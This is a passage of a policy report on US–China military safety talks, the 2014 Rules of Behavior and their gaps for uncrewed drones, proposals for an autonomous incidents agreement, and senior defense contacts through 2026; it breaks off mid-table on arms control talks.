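American and Chinese officers have held six rounds of safety talks under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) since China ended the boycott it began in 2022. These talks have the most practical reason to cover AI, because both countries are building drones that will encounter the other's crewed ships. But no public account of the six rounds mentions AI or uncrewed craft, so the evidence for each round is graded "no public trace".

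### How a round works

A working group meets twice a year, once in each country, and an annual session follows the second meeting. At the annual session, the two delegations review the year's working groups, assess progress and discuss future meetings, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024). More senior officers lead the annual session. In 2024, Colonel Ian Francis led the US side at the first working group, and Major General Jay Bargeron led it at the annual session, opposite Rear Admiral Wang Qiang of the PLA Navy's headquarters.

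*China, US hold maritime safety talks in Hawaii* (Zhao, 2025) gives the fullest public description of what the officers do. They exchange views on the current situation and review "typical encounters" at sea and in the air. They then compare the past year's conduct with the Rules of Behavior, a 2014 memorandum on how the two forces should act when they meet. Finally, they discuss safety improvements and topics for the next year.

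The talks could therefore cover drones if one was involved in an encounter under review, or if one side proposed drones as a topic for the following year. Neither government publishes the list of encounters or the list of topics.

### Six rounds since 2024

The table combines the American and Chinese accounts. The public accounts of the two 2026 rounds all seem to come from the Chinese side.

| Round | Participants | Stated subjects |
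|---|---|---|
| Honolulu, 3–4 April 2024 | 18 officials a side; US Indo-Pacific Command, Pacific Fleet and Pacific Air Forces; PLA | Safety incidents of recent years; use of the Rules since 2021 |
| Qingdao, 6–8 November 2024 | The same US commands and the US Coast Guard; PLA Navy and Air Force | Recent encounters; best safety practices; review of the year's talks |
| Shanghai, 2–3 April 2025 | As in Qingdao | US: unsafe PLA actions. China: US reconnaissance, surveys and drills |
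| Honolulu, 18–20 November 2025 | The same US bodies; PLA | Typical encounters; yearly check of the Rules; agenda for 2026 |
| Hawaii, 28–29 May 2026 | Representatives of both militaries | Use of the Rules since the 2025 meeting; safety measures |
| Shanghai, 18–20 November 2026 | Representatives of both militaries | Yearly check of the Rules; safety measures; agenda for 2027 |

The maritime talks have stayed closer to schedule than the policy talks, which lapsed for 15 months in 2024 and 2025. The April 2025 maritime round in Shanghai took place during that lapse. AP's *US and Chinese military officials hold talks on maritime security* described it as the first working-level military meeting of Donald Trump's second term.

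It is less clear whether the talks have made encounters safer. At the time of the first Honolulu round, a senior US military official told CNN that unsafe behavior between the two countries' aircraft had declined. But in January 2024, three months before the maritime talks resumed, two US defense officials had told CNN that dangerous intercepts had eased, so the talks can't have caused the initial improvement. An order from the Chinese leadership around the time of the Woodside summit seems a more likely explanation, though no public document confirms such an order.

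The two sides still disagree about what makes encounters dangerous. In April 2024 the Chinese delegation objected to actions that endanger China's sovereignty "under the guise of freedom of navigation", as Jiang (2024) reports in *China and US hold military maritime meeting*. It made much the same objection in November 2025, and in May 2026 it also complained of "close-in reconnaissance and harassment", according to The Standard. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2025) described the purpose of the April 2025 round as reducing unsafe acts by the PLA.

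Both governments have since softened their public language. In November 2025, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (2025) referred to unsafe "encounters" without blaming either side. A year later, the Chinese navy's statement on the Shanghai round had no warning about sovereignty, at least in the version in Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen during that round, which probably influenced the wording.

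Chinese outlets differ on whether the delegations in Shanghai settled the agenda for 2027. Xinhua and Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported that they agreed on it, but China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reported only that they "exchanged ideas" on topics. None of the three reports named a topic.

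The accounts don't describe any encounter with crewed or uncrewed craft, so they are weak evidence about which incidents the officers discussed. They are better evidence that the two sides have not adopted a new rule on drones, because the two governments would probably publicize one. The Diplomat's *No More Dangerous Intercepts for US, China Miltary Aircraft?* (2015) reported that when the two sides added rules for air-to-air encounters in September 2015, a spokesman for China's defense ministry announced it within days of the signing.

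Joe Biden and Xi discussed AI by phone the day before the first round of talks opened in Honolulu, according to CNN. Nothing suggests that they asked their officers to discuss it there.

### What the Rules of Behavior require

The US and Chinese defense ministers signed the Rules in November 2014. The Rules are voluntary and mostly apply older agreements to encounters between the two militaries. The preamble, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014), cites the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the MMCA and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which Pacific navies had adopted that April. The code offers safety procedures, basic communications plans and maneuvering instructions, according to *Pacific Naval Leaders Agree to Adopt Sea Guidelines* (Marshall,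 2014).

Under the two countries' existing provisions, ships should follow the collision regulations, keep a safe distance and communicate by agreed signals and frequencies. Commanders should not shine lights at another ship's bridge or point lasers at its personnel. Neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels or aircraft without explicit consent. In *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, describes these provisions and argues that the two countries should update them for drones.

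The 2015 supplement on encounters between aircraft calls for safe separation and clear communication, and includes the radio frequencies for distress calls. It also discourages uncivil language and "unfriendly physical gestures" by aircrew, according to The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents*.

The drafters did not address the main dispute, which is over US operations near China. The Rules leave each side's position unchanged on military activity in an exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from shore where the coastal state controls the resources. China-US Focus' *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) predicted within days of the signing that the Rules would not prevent some incidents for this reason. The risky intercepts that the Pentagon later counted support that prediction. The Japan Times (2015) noted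 that the two countries' safety protocols contain exceptions and that the two sides sometimes interpret them differently.

### Whether an uncrewed craft counts

The Rules apply to "military vessels", a category that includes warships and naval auxiliaries. Zlomek (2021), in *The Siren's Song of Coast Guard Behavioral Norms in the Western Pacific*, sets out both definitions while arguing that the Rules could also cover coast guards. For warships, the drafters borrowed Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which sets four conditions:

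- The ship belongs to a state's armed forces.
- It carries external marks of its nationality.
- A commissioned officer commands it.
- It has a crew under military discipline.

An uncrewed vessel can easily meet the first two conditions, and a lawyer could argue that an officer on shore meets the third. The obstacle is the fourth, which requires a crew. Remote operators might count as one, but a vessel that steers itself may have no operators.

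Shugart concludes that the Rules appear to exclude uncrewed warships. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that the definitions seem to exclude all uncrewed systems. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organization, helped fund Shugart's research.

The broader claim is probably too strong, because of how the Rules define auxiliaries. A naval auxiliary is a vessel other than a warship that the armed forces own or exclusively control, and that is on government, non-commercial service. Unlike the definition of a warship, this one doesn't require a crew. The San Remo Manual, a guide to the law of naval warfare published by the ICRC, defines both terms the same way. Zlomek uses the auxiliary category to argue that Chinese coast guard ships fall under the Rules even if they aren't warships. The same argument would work for an unarmed American survey drone.

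The term "auxiliary" fits less naturally when a drone is armed and built to fight. Small craft may not even count as "vessels". Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, written to support the US Navy's drone planning, treats the legal status of uncrewed surface craft as a question the Navy still has to answer.

How the rules apply to uncrewed aircraft is also unclear. Shugart argues that the collision-avoidance provisions become ambiguous when one of the aircraft has no pilot on board, though not that the definitions leave out uncrewed aircraft. The supplement gives little guidance for encounters between two uncrewed aircraft.

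### The glider that China seized in 2016

The United States and China have already had a dispute over what kind of object an underwater drone was. On 15 December 2016, a small boat from a Chinese navy ship took the drone, a US Navy glider, out of the South China Sea about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. The glider had been measuring water temperature and salinity, and the USNS *Bowditch*, an American survey ship, was about to recover it. According to the Pentagon, the *Bowditch* radioed to ask for the glider back, and the Chinese ship acknowledged the call but ignored the request. China returned the glider five days later.

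The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel" of the United States. If it was a vessel, it was probably also a naval auxiliary, which the Rules barred China from salvaging without consent. But the Rules do not protect stray devices, and China's defense ministry said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to keep it from endangering other ships.

Analysts soon called for the two countries to agree on how to handle such cases. Both were planning networks of underwater robots, as Huang reported in *China and US 'need rules' for underwater drone clashes*. Ten years later, neither government has announced such an agreement. The 2016 case was fairly easy to resolve, because the *Bowditch* was close enough to see what happened and claim the glider at once.

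### An uncrewed vessel meets a destroyer

The Rules depend in places on having people on board. In a hypothetical encounter, an unarmed, uncrewed US Navy vessel is sailing through the South China Sea while an operator in California supervises it by satellite. A Chinese destroyer approaches from the vessel's left on a crossing course.

To identify the drone, the destroyer's officers can read its hull markings and lights and pick up any position signal it broadcasts, none of which requires a crew. But they can't see whether a person or a computer is steering. They also have to decide whether the drone is a military vessel under the Rules, which depends on the unsettled definitions.

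The destroyer calls the drone on the usual ship-to-ship frequency. On a crewed ship, the officer of the watch would answer. As Shugart notes, an uncrewed craft may not have the equipment to reply. The designers could have the call relayed to California, but the relay would fail if the satellite link did. If nobody answers, the Chinese officers can't tell whether the link is down, the Americans are ignoring them, or nobody is listening. The Rules also contain no guidance against jamming a drone's control link.

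Under the collision regulations, the destroyer has to give way because the drone is on its right. The drone should hold its course and speed, then maneuver if the destroyer doesn't turn. Software with radar and cameras can do this, so keeping a safe distance is the easiest part of the Rules to automate. But the regulations also require every vessel to keep a lookout "by sight and hearing", and it is unclear whether cameras and microphones satisfy that.

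Now suppose the destroyer deliberately keeps coming. If the two vessels are two nautical miles apart and closing at 30 knots, the operator has four minutes to notice the problem, understand it and send an order, or must leave the decision to the software. The Chinese captain may even want to see which happens. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns in *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), the longer report behind Shugart's article, that a navy might provoke an uncrewed craft to learn how it reacts. A captain has a strong reason not to try the same maneuver against a crewed ship, because it would endanger sailors.

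When the drone swerves toward the destroyer, the Chinese officers can't easily tell why. It may be avoiding a fishing boat, or its software may have failed. A human captain could explain by radio, and the officers could judge the captain's tone of voice and the behavior of people on deck, but with the drone they have only the movement of the hull. The restrictions on lights and lasers also offer much less protection, because the Rules clearly prohibit shining a laser at a sailor's eyes but don't mention blinding a camera used in place of a sailor.

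If an American drone broke down and a Chinese destroyer took it in tow, the two governments would repeat their 2016 dispute over China's seizure of a US Navy underwater drone. An American captain who met an unresponsive Chinese drone near an aircraft carrier would have the same difficulties as the destroyer's captain. Both navies therefore have some interest in clearer rules.

### The proposal for an autonomous incidents agreement

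Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed such rules in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Their "international autonomous incidents agreement" would set rules of the road for military systems that make some of their own decisions, especially at sea and in the air. Its main model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. They also draw on maritime prize law, which for centuries governed how warships and privateers behaved far from anyone who could give them orders.

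The agreement would make autonomous systems more predictable and clarify whether a human had intended a system's actions. Governments could share information about deployments in disputed areas, consult through military channels after an incident, and use a hotline during one. Horowitz and Scharre wanted the rules to be self-enforcing where possible, so that breaking one would hurt the side that broke it. Under a "shoot-second" posture, for example, an autonomous ship never fires first but will return fire. If both sides adopted it, neither would gain by starting a fight.

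They also considered marking autonomous craft with lights, paint or radio signals, but argued that degrees of autonomy are hard to define and that a signal the other side trusts but misunderstands could be worse than none. Another option was to keep such craft out of certain areas. They argued that governments are least willing to accept such limits where the risk of escalation is greatest, since staying out might look like giving up a claim.

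Shugart turned the idea into specific changes to the US–China texts. CNAS tested a draft at a 2023 workshop with current and former US officials, including some from the Pentagon. One participant guessed that people had spent more hours on such measures for drones that day than in all the time before it, according to Founders Pledge. The published version offers three options:

- The United States declares that it will apply the existing agreements to its own uncrewed craft, alone or with allies.
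- The two countries make small amendments that explicitly extend the agreements to uncrewed craft.
- They negotiate a fuller agreement, including a way to report that a drone is out of control and a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms.

The United States could adopt the first option without China's consent. Shugart told Breaking Defense that clear, public rules would benefit the United States even if no other country followed them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) again suggests an autonomous incidents agreement modeled on the 1972 agreement.

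### The objections

Autonomy is hard to define, but Shugart largely avoids the problem by covering every uncrewed craft, whether a person or software is steering. This also makes compliance easier to verify. Anyone with radar can see whether a boat kept its distance, but an inspector would need access to the software to tell a remotely piloted boat from an autonomous one, and neither military is likely to allow that. The CNAS report therefore recommends rules about position, movement, markings and broadcasts, and advises against rules that depend on how a craft is controlled or when its software would open fire.

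Even this might not satisfy Beijing. According to the CNAS report, Chinese experts tend to see verification as an advantage for the stronger side, and China prefers to establish trust before accepting it. Rules based on what each navy can already observe would be less intrusive than inspections. But they would not cover how the software behaves in a crisis, which is what many people worry about most.

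China's opposition to US operations near its coast is probably the biggest obstacle. Rules that protect American drones, like a reliable hotline, would make it easier for the Pentagon to keep operating there. A commentary from a Beijing think tank, SCSPI's *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, argues that drones need a coastal state's consent to do marine research in its exclusive economic zone, and that other drones there must respect that state's rights. On this view, the two sides should first settle whether the drones may be there.

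The 2014 negotiators had the same disagreement about crewed ships and set it aside by leaving both legal positions unchanged. Negotiators could do the same for drones, but China would gain less. Both countries want to avoid a collision that kills sailors or pilots and forces their leaders to respond, while the loss of a drone is much easier to tolerate. Shugart acknowledges this and suggests that drones could even be useful in a crisis, because a government can destroy one to show resolve without killing anyone. Scenario exercises also indicated that the proposed measures might not work in a full-blown crisis.

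Past attempts to extend the Rules have had mixed results. The two sides agreed on the air-to-air supplement in less than a year. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi committed to pursue similar rules for their coast guards, but the commitment had produced nothing when Zlomek wrote six years later. Zlomek wondered whether China preferred its coast guard to stay unpredictable. Efforts to cover drones could also stall if either military finds uncertainty about drones useful.

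### Whether anyone took the idea to the maritime talks

There is no public evidence that either side has proposed an autonomous incidents agreement, or a smaller amendment on drones, in the MMCA talks. The idea could have reached those talks, since Shugart's report recommends negotiating the smaller changes through the existing US–China maritime consultations, and Pentagon officials attended the workshop on the draft. On the Chinese side, Zhou Bo, then still in the PLA, argued in February 2020 for US–China confidence-building measures that would cover military AI, and used the 1972 agreement as an example.

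After the November 2026 round, the Chinese military commentator Song Zhongping told Global Times that the two militaries need to refine their rules regularly. Song didn't mention drones, and neither Song's remarks nor Zhou's article shows what the PLA's delegates raised at the talks.

Drones have probably come up at least once in six rounds. The officers spend part of each round reviewing encounters, and Horowitz and Scharre noted in 2021 that drones had already been involved in escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas. A formal proposal to amend the Rules is less likely, because the officers at these talks work for operational commands and the two defense ministers signed the Rules. A delegation could ask what the other side's drones will do when a ship approaches, but an amendment would probably need approval from well above a colonel or a rear admiral.

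## Contacts between ministers, military chiefs and theater commanders

A drone amendment to the Rules of Behavior would probably need approval from people far more senior than the officers at the maritime talks. The two countries' senior defense officials and commanders have held seven formal calls and meetings since December 2023. As far as the public record shows, neither government has mentioned AI, autonomous weapons or uncrewed craft in connection with any, so all seven get the grade "no public trace".

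| Date and place | Participants | Main American points | Main Chinese points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2023, video | General Charles Q. Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs; General Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department | Avoiding miscalculation; direct lines of communication | Carrying out the presidents' agreement on military ties |
| 16 April 2024, video | Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin; Defense Minister Dong Jun | Open channels; freedom of navigation; Ukraine; North Korea | Taiwan; South China Sea |
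| 31 May 2024, Singapore | Austin; Dong | PLA activity around Taiwan; crisis communication | Taiwan; steadier military ties |
| 29 August 2024, Beijing | Jake Sullivan, national security adviser; General Zhang Youxia, vice chairman of the Central Military Commission | Taiwan; South China Sea; Russia; cyberspace | Taiwan, including US arms sales |
| 10 September 2024, video | Admiral Samuel Paparo, Indo-Pacific commander; General Wu Yanan, Southern Theater commander | Misperception; PLA tactics in the South China Sea | Issues of common concern |
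| 9 September 2025, video | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth; Dong | No wish for conflict | Taiwan; respect for core interests |
| 31 October 2025, Kuala Lumpur | Hegseth; Dong | Taiwan; South China Sea; US allies | Policy dialogue; equality and respect |

### Senior contacts resume

Brown and Liu spoke five weeks after the Woodside summit. Arab News' *US-China conclude two days of military talks in Washington* (2024) described their call as the first senior military communication since August 2022, although Austin had met China's defense minister in Cambodia that November. According to Kuramitsu, Brown's office reported that he had asked for "substantive dialogue" to make misunderstandings less likely. A week later, Chinese defense ministry spokesman Senior Colonel Wu Qian said the call had produced "positive and constructive outcomes" and asked the United States for "concrete actions". Neither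 side announced a specific agreement, but the policy talks resumed 18 days after the call.

These accounts are too general to show whether AI came up. Two of Sullivan's trips are more informative, because American officials mentioned AI when describing his meetings with a diplomat. In January 2024 Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, in Bangkok. The US embassy in Beijing reported that they had noted progress on military communication and discussed holding a dialogue on AI that spring.

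In late August Sullivan met both Wang and Zhang in Beijing. The White House's summary of the Wang talks mentions AI safety and risk, but its summary of the Zhang meeting, published a day later, does not. Different drafting habits can't easily explain the omission, since the same press office wrote both summaries. Sullivan probably treated AI as a matter for the diplomats and did not discuss it at length with Zhang. The nearest subject in the Zhang summary is cyberspace, where Sullivan wanted both countries to avoid miscalculation and escalation.

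If Sullivan did not raise AI with Zhang, he missed a useful opportunity. Unlike Dong, Zhang sat on the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Phillip Saunders and Samuel King, who study the PLA's foreign contacts using a National Defense University database, point out this difference in rank in *From Pandemic to Purges* (2026). They note that Dong also lacks the title of state councilor, which earlier defense ministers customarily held.

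The two meetings between Austin and Dong restored contact between the ministers after a gap of 17 months. In April each side mostly repeated its known positions. In Singapore, in one of ten meetings that Dong held at that year's Shangri-La Dialogue, they planned for theater commanders to speak in the coming months and for the crisis communications group to meet by the end of the year.

### The first call between theater commanders

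American commanders had been asking for a call with their Chinese counterparts since the spring of 2021. They wanted this channel most because theater commanders control the forces that would meet in a crisis. If an American and a Chinese destroyer collided in the South China Sea, Dong could pass a message to people in Beijing, while Wu could tell nearby Chinese ships to stay clear and Paparo could do the same with American ones. Commanders would also be well placed to find out what orders a stray drone had received and who gave them.

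Paparo and Wu finally spoke almost ten months after Woodside. Neither government has explained the delay. Part of it may have been practical, since the two sides had no established routine for these calls and Paparo had several possible counterparts. He had also taken over from Admiral John Aquilino only in May 2024. But problems like these should take only weeks to solve.

The order of events suggests that a better explanation is China's old preference for reaching agreement at the top before starting activities below. China had no defense minister until late December 2023. The ministers first spoke in April 2024 and discussed the commanders' calls in May. Sullivan and Zhang took up the plan in August, and the commanders' call followed 12 days later.

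It may also show who could approve the call. More than three months passed after Dong discussed it with Austin, but less than two weeks after Zhang discussed it with Sullivan. (The staffs may of course have fixed the date before Sullivan arrived, so that the visit would have something to announce.)

Beijing probably had little wish to hurry either, because a direct line between commanders, like a hotline, would make US operations near China safer. That would explain why the PLA ignored earlier requests, but the obvious reason it accepted this one is the presidents' agreement.

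During the call, Paparo urged the PLA to reconsider dangerous tactics in the South China Sea. Indo-Pacific Command described the exchange as constructive and respectful, and the Chinese ministry reported an in-depth exchange on common concerns. Neither account mentions AI or drones. The Chinese account is so brief that this omission is almost no evidence that the subjects weren't discussed. The omission from the American account is somewhat stronger evidence, because that account includes a specific complaint about how the PLA operates.

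Wu's command covers the South China Sea, but the Eastern Theater Command is responsible for Taiwan. So after the call, Paparo still had no working line to the general who would direct a blockade or invasion of the island. The September call seems to be the only one between theater commanders that the two governments have announced.

### Dong declines to meet Austin in Vientiane

The improvement in top-level contacts lasted until November 2024, when defense ministers from across Asia gathered in Vientiane, Laos. The Pentagon offered a meeting between Austin and Dong, but China declined, citing US arms sales to Taiwan, a senior American defense official told reporters.

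Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, reports that the latest sales, of air defense systems and radars worth up to almost $2 billion in total, had come in late October. The timing makes China's explanation plausible, but the American official doubted that it was sincere, pointing out that Beijing had given a series of reasons for not talking in recent years, including sanctions, the balloon and Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

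Other events that month partly support that doubt. Officers from both countries held maritime safety talks in Qingdao from 6 to 8 November, after the arms sales. Biden and Xi met in Peru later that month, days before the Vientiane conference. So the sales did not stop contact above or below the ministers. Refusing one meeting with Austin let Beijing protest while giving up little, especially since Austin had only two months left in office.

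Dong was reportedly under investigation for corruption around this time, but that is unlikely to explain why Beijing refused a meeting with the US defense secretary. Officers under investigation usually can't travel abroad or meet foreigners, yet Dong traveled to Laos and held other meetings there, according to Saunders and King. Beijing was evidently willing to let him meet other foreign defense ministers.

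Because of the refusal, the defense channels missed an early chance to take up AI. In Peru, Biden and Xi had just affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A meeting of ministers that week would have been a natural place to ask what the statement meant for the two militaries. It is unclear whether Austin would have asked. American officials also conceded to Robertson that the talks achieve little.

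### Hegseth and Dong in 2025

The ministers did not speak again for almost ten months. Dong met no foreign counterparts between January and March 2025. In May, China sent academics from its National Defense University to the Shangri-La Dialogue instead of the minister. Saunders and King suggest that Dong may have stayed away to favor China's Xiangshan Forum, or because Beijing was reluctant to deal with Hegseth at the time. Both motives are believable. Hegseth had said that year that China was "credibly preparing" to use force to change Asia's balance of power, and Taipei Times (2025) reports that Beijing sharply rebuked him for the remark.

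Reuters' *China's defence minister holds call with US counterpart, Xinhua reports* (2025) reports that Hegseth requested the video call of 9 September 2025, which ended a gap in contact. He told Dong that the United States did not intend to provoke a conflict, and repeated this when they met in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October. At that meeting, Dong replied that China hoped to see "concrete action" to support such statements, according to The Star's *US defence secretary joins Trump on China trip in rare diplomatic move* (2026).

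The Kuala Lumpur meeting came a day after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. It lasted about 75 minutes, according to Bloomberg's *Hegseth Voices Concern Over China's Naval Activity Near Taiwan* (2025). In the Pentagon statement quoted by The Washington Times (2025), Hegseth expressed "serious U.S. concerns" about Chinese activities in the South China Sea, around Taiwan and toward American allies. According to the Chinese summary, which was friendlier in tone, Dong wanted the two countries to "strengthen policy-level dialogue" and build a military relationship based on equality and respect.

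A photograph from the meeting shows Paparo sitting to Hegseth's right. A Chinese scholar, Zhuo Hua, told Global Times (2025) that including the leaders of frontline forces showed both sides' interest in managing risk. The newspaper inferred from protocol that the Chinese side had probably brought commanders from the Southern Theater Command too, but it did not report who attended. If one of them did attend, the people who would have to handle an encounter between drones had a good opportunity to discuss it, but their attendance alone would not show that they did.

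After the meeting, Hegseth posted that he and his Chinese counterpart had spoken again and agreed to "set up military-to-military channels to deconflict and deescalate any problems that arise", according to Fox News. He said more meetings on the channels were "coming soon". Beijing did not immediately comment.

It is unclear how much of this was new. The two militaries already had a defense telephone link, a crisis communications group and regular maritime talks. Hegseth may have meant additional channels, or only that the existing ones would be used. The two ministers also seem to have emphasized different things. Hegseth's post is about handling incidents, while Dong's "policy-level dialogue" sounds more like the annual policy talks, which resumed that December. At those talks, according to the U.S. Department of War, the Pentagon asked again for "a wider range" of military communications,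 so it evidently did not think the Kuala Lumpur meeting had settled the matter.

Neither minister connected the channels with AI in published remarks. The two sides could use a channel for "any problems that arise" to discuss a malfunctioning autonomous weapon, but they could also use the existing telephone link, which is not considered an AI channel.

Some analysts credit American pressure for the warmer contacts. Paul Buchanan, a security analyst in New Zealand, told Robson that Washington had shown resolve by accepting the costs of the trade dispute and could now offer military cooperation as an "olive branch". This may explain part of the change, but the Pentagon also became less critical of China in public between October and December 2025, and Beijing had long made respectful treatment a condition for military ties. The contacts may therefore have improved because Washington became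 easier to deal with rather than tougher.

### A banquet in Beijing, and two reported visits

Hegseth went to Beijing with Trump in May 2026. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls this the first time a defense secretary had accompanied a president to China. Wang and Wei, of the South China Morning Post, say only that it was the first time in decades.

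Before the summit, one of Wang and Wei's sources suggested that Hegseth and Dong might hold separate negotiations, but they apparently did not. Dong attended the presidents' meetings and talked with Hegseth at the state banquet. Two weeks later, the Chinese defense ministry confirmed that the two had exchanged views on military ties and "issues of mutual concern" (Jiang 2026, *Chinese, US defense chiefs discuss military ties during Trump visit*). The ministry named none of the issues. The conversation is graded "no public trace" for AI, a technical subject poorly suited to a banquet.

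CSIS suggests that there was no separate meeting because Washington has long tried not to treat China's defense minister as the secretary's proper counterpart. The concern is reasonable, since Dong doesn't command forces, but Hegseth still met with him for 75 minutes in Kuala Lumpur. American officials may be stricter about this in Beijing, where they could ask to see someone from the Central Military Commission instead. A crowded summit schedule would explain the lack of a meeting just as well.

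In August, The Star's *Claims Hegseth ‘on verge of losing job’ raise questions about future US-China* (2026) cited several sources who said Trump was losing patience with Defense Secretary Hegseth over the stalled war with Iran. By November, though, reporters were asking about another trip, having heard that Hegseth and the US Pacific commander might soon visit China.

On 13 November, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, the Chinese ministry's spokesman, neither confirmed nor denied the reports, saying only that the two defense establishments had "maintained coordination on dialogues at different levels", according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). That answer is consistent with a visit in preparation, a visit that had fallen through, or no firm plan.

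No public source confirms that either visit had taken place by early December. Hegseth could have joined Trump's trip to Shenzhen in November, but a full meeting with Dong there would have been hard to arrange because Dong was in Britain on 19 November, while leaders were gathering in Shenzhen, for talks with the British defense secretary (China Military Online, *Chinese Defense Minister holds talks with British Counterpart*, 2026).

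A visit by the Pacific commander would arguably matter more than one by Hegseth, because it could give the two theater commanders enough time together to discuss particular incidents. A meeting in China would also be easier to arrange than one in Hawaii, because PLA regulations limit officers outside foreign affairs posts to one trip abroad a year.

Trump and Xi agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent announced this understanding while Dong, China's defense minister, was on another continent.

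### When the counterparts disappear

China's purge of senior officers has made these contacts harder to sustain. Since 2023 investigators have removed two former defense ministers and five of the six military members of the Central Military Commission. Two of the five had taken part in the talks with the United States. Zhang had met Sullivan and Liu had spoken with Brown, and both were removed in January 2026.

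The figures that Saunders and King collected show how far the pool of available officers shrank:

| Senior PLA meetings with foreign counterparts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All senior officers | 86 | 53 |
| Dong Jun | 57 | 43 |
| Everyone else | 29 | 10 |
| Held overseas | 43 | 18 |

Dong's meetings fell by a quarter, while everyone else's fell by almost two-thirds. Zhang held 18 such meetings in 2023, nine in 2024 and one in 2025, on a trip to Moscow. The other vice chairman, General He Weidong, disappeared from public view in March 2025, and the Communist Party expelled him that October. This left Dong as the only officer senior enough to receive foreign ministers.

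The ministers' channel with the United States survived because Dong stayed in office. Saunders and King list the United States among the countries the PLA prioritized in 2025, along with Russia, Pakistan, Vietnam and Cambodia. The chiefs' channel fared worse. Liu still met foreign officers in 2025, including the head of Britain's armed forces, but neither side announced a second call with an American chairman. As of July 2026, China had not named a permanent replacement for Liu on the commission.

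Sullivan's meeting with Zhang Youxia has no obvious successor either. General Zhang Shengmin became a vice chairman of the commission in October 2025, but he comes from its discipline inspection arm, which investigates officers. That background is unpromising for talks about how the PLA uses software in combat, though as vice chairman he could still carry a message to Xi.

The American officials changed too. Austin and Sullivan left office with Biden in January 2025, and Trump dismissed Brown the next month. Of the four Americans who took part in the contacts of 2023 and 2024, only Paparo was still in the same post that spring. But the US government normally fills a vacancy and tells other governments whom to call, while a Chinese officer can stop appearing for months before anyone abroad learns why. In the meantime, the Pentagon doesn't know whether an unanswered request is a political signal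 or a sign of an investigation.

This uncertainty is a particular problem for a new subject such as AI. Two officers who meet regularly can raise it one year, consult their experts and return to it the next. If one of them disappears, the successor may know only what is in the file. A successor who has seen several superiors removed may also stick to approved talking points with Americans. That would be a sensible precaution, though no Chinese officer has publicly described doing this.

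Contacts between mid-level officials have been steadier. Major General Ye Jiang led the Chinese side in the policy talks of September 2024 and December 2025, and the maritime talks continued throughout. These officials could have kept a discussion of AI going while the people in senior posts were replaced.

The purges also can't explain why AI was missing from the start. Liu and Zhang were in office when they spoke with Brown and Sullivan, and the accounts of those conversations don't mention AI. The PLA does let foreigners see some such technology. Saunders and King report that it brought uncrewed systems to several of its 2025 exercises with other countries, partly to show off what China can build.

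Saunders and King expect fewer senior meetings than normal until China appoints permanent replacements, probably by the Party congress in fall 2027. Until then, an American who wants to discuss military AI with a senior Chinese officer will mostly have to talk to Dong, who would need to take the question to someone else.

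## The arms control consultations and their suspension

American and Chinese diplomats have a separate channel for nuclear weapons and other arms control. They last used it on 6 November 2023, in Washington. By May 2024, China had turned down a second round. In July 2024 it announced that it was holding off on further talks, and it had not resumed them by early December 2026.

Neither government mentioned AI in its account of the November 2023 meeting, so the meeting is graded "no public trace". The omission is stronger evidence that AI was not discussed than it would be for most of the defense talks, because the head of China's delegation has discussed AI in similar consultations with others, and China's foreign ministry reported those discussions.

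### Who runs the channel

The State Department's arms control bureau and the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department run these consultations. Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, led the American side, and her counterpart was Sun Xiaobo. Neither worked for a defense ministry. Sun's department develops policy on arms control, nonproliferation and export controls and organizes treaty negotiations, according to the ministry.

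Pentagon officials joined Stewart's delegation, along with officials from the National Security Council and the Energy Department, which builds US nuclear warheads. In *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, an April 2024 Arms Control Association interview, Stewart said the United States had made a point of bringing an interagency group, while China had involved different agencies only "to a certain degree". She wanted future delegations to include "the best expertise", which suggests that the Chinese team had few people who could talk about China's nuclear forces.

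AI was at least as suitable a topic for this channel as for the defense policy talks, because both delegations came from offices that were working on it. Stewart's bureau was recruiting countries to the Political Declaration on military AI, and Sun's department was discussing AI with other governments and the United Nations.

### What each side reported

Accounts differ on how long the two countries had gone without such a meeting. Kuramitsu (2023), in *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*, puts the gap at nearly five years, counting from talks in Beijing in 2018. Wang, in *US calls on China to ‘help avert unconstrained arms race’*, dates the last talks to July 2019. US officials told Reuters there had been none since the Obama administration (*US says China reveals little in arms control talks*). These sources were probably counting different kinds of meeting.

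The American column below comes from the State Department's statement, as Kuramitsu and Wang report it. The Chinese column comes from the Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023).

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| China's nuclear forces | More transparency | Absent |
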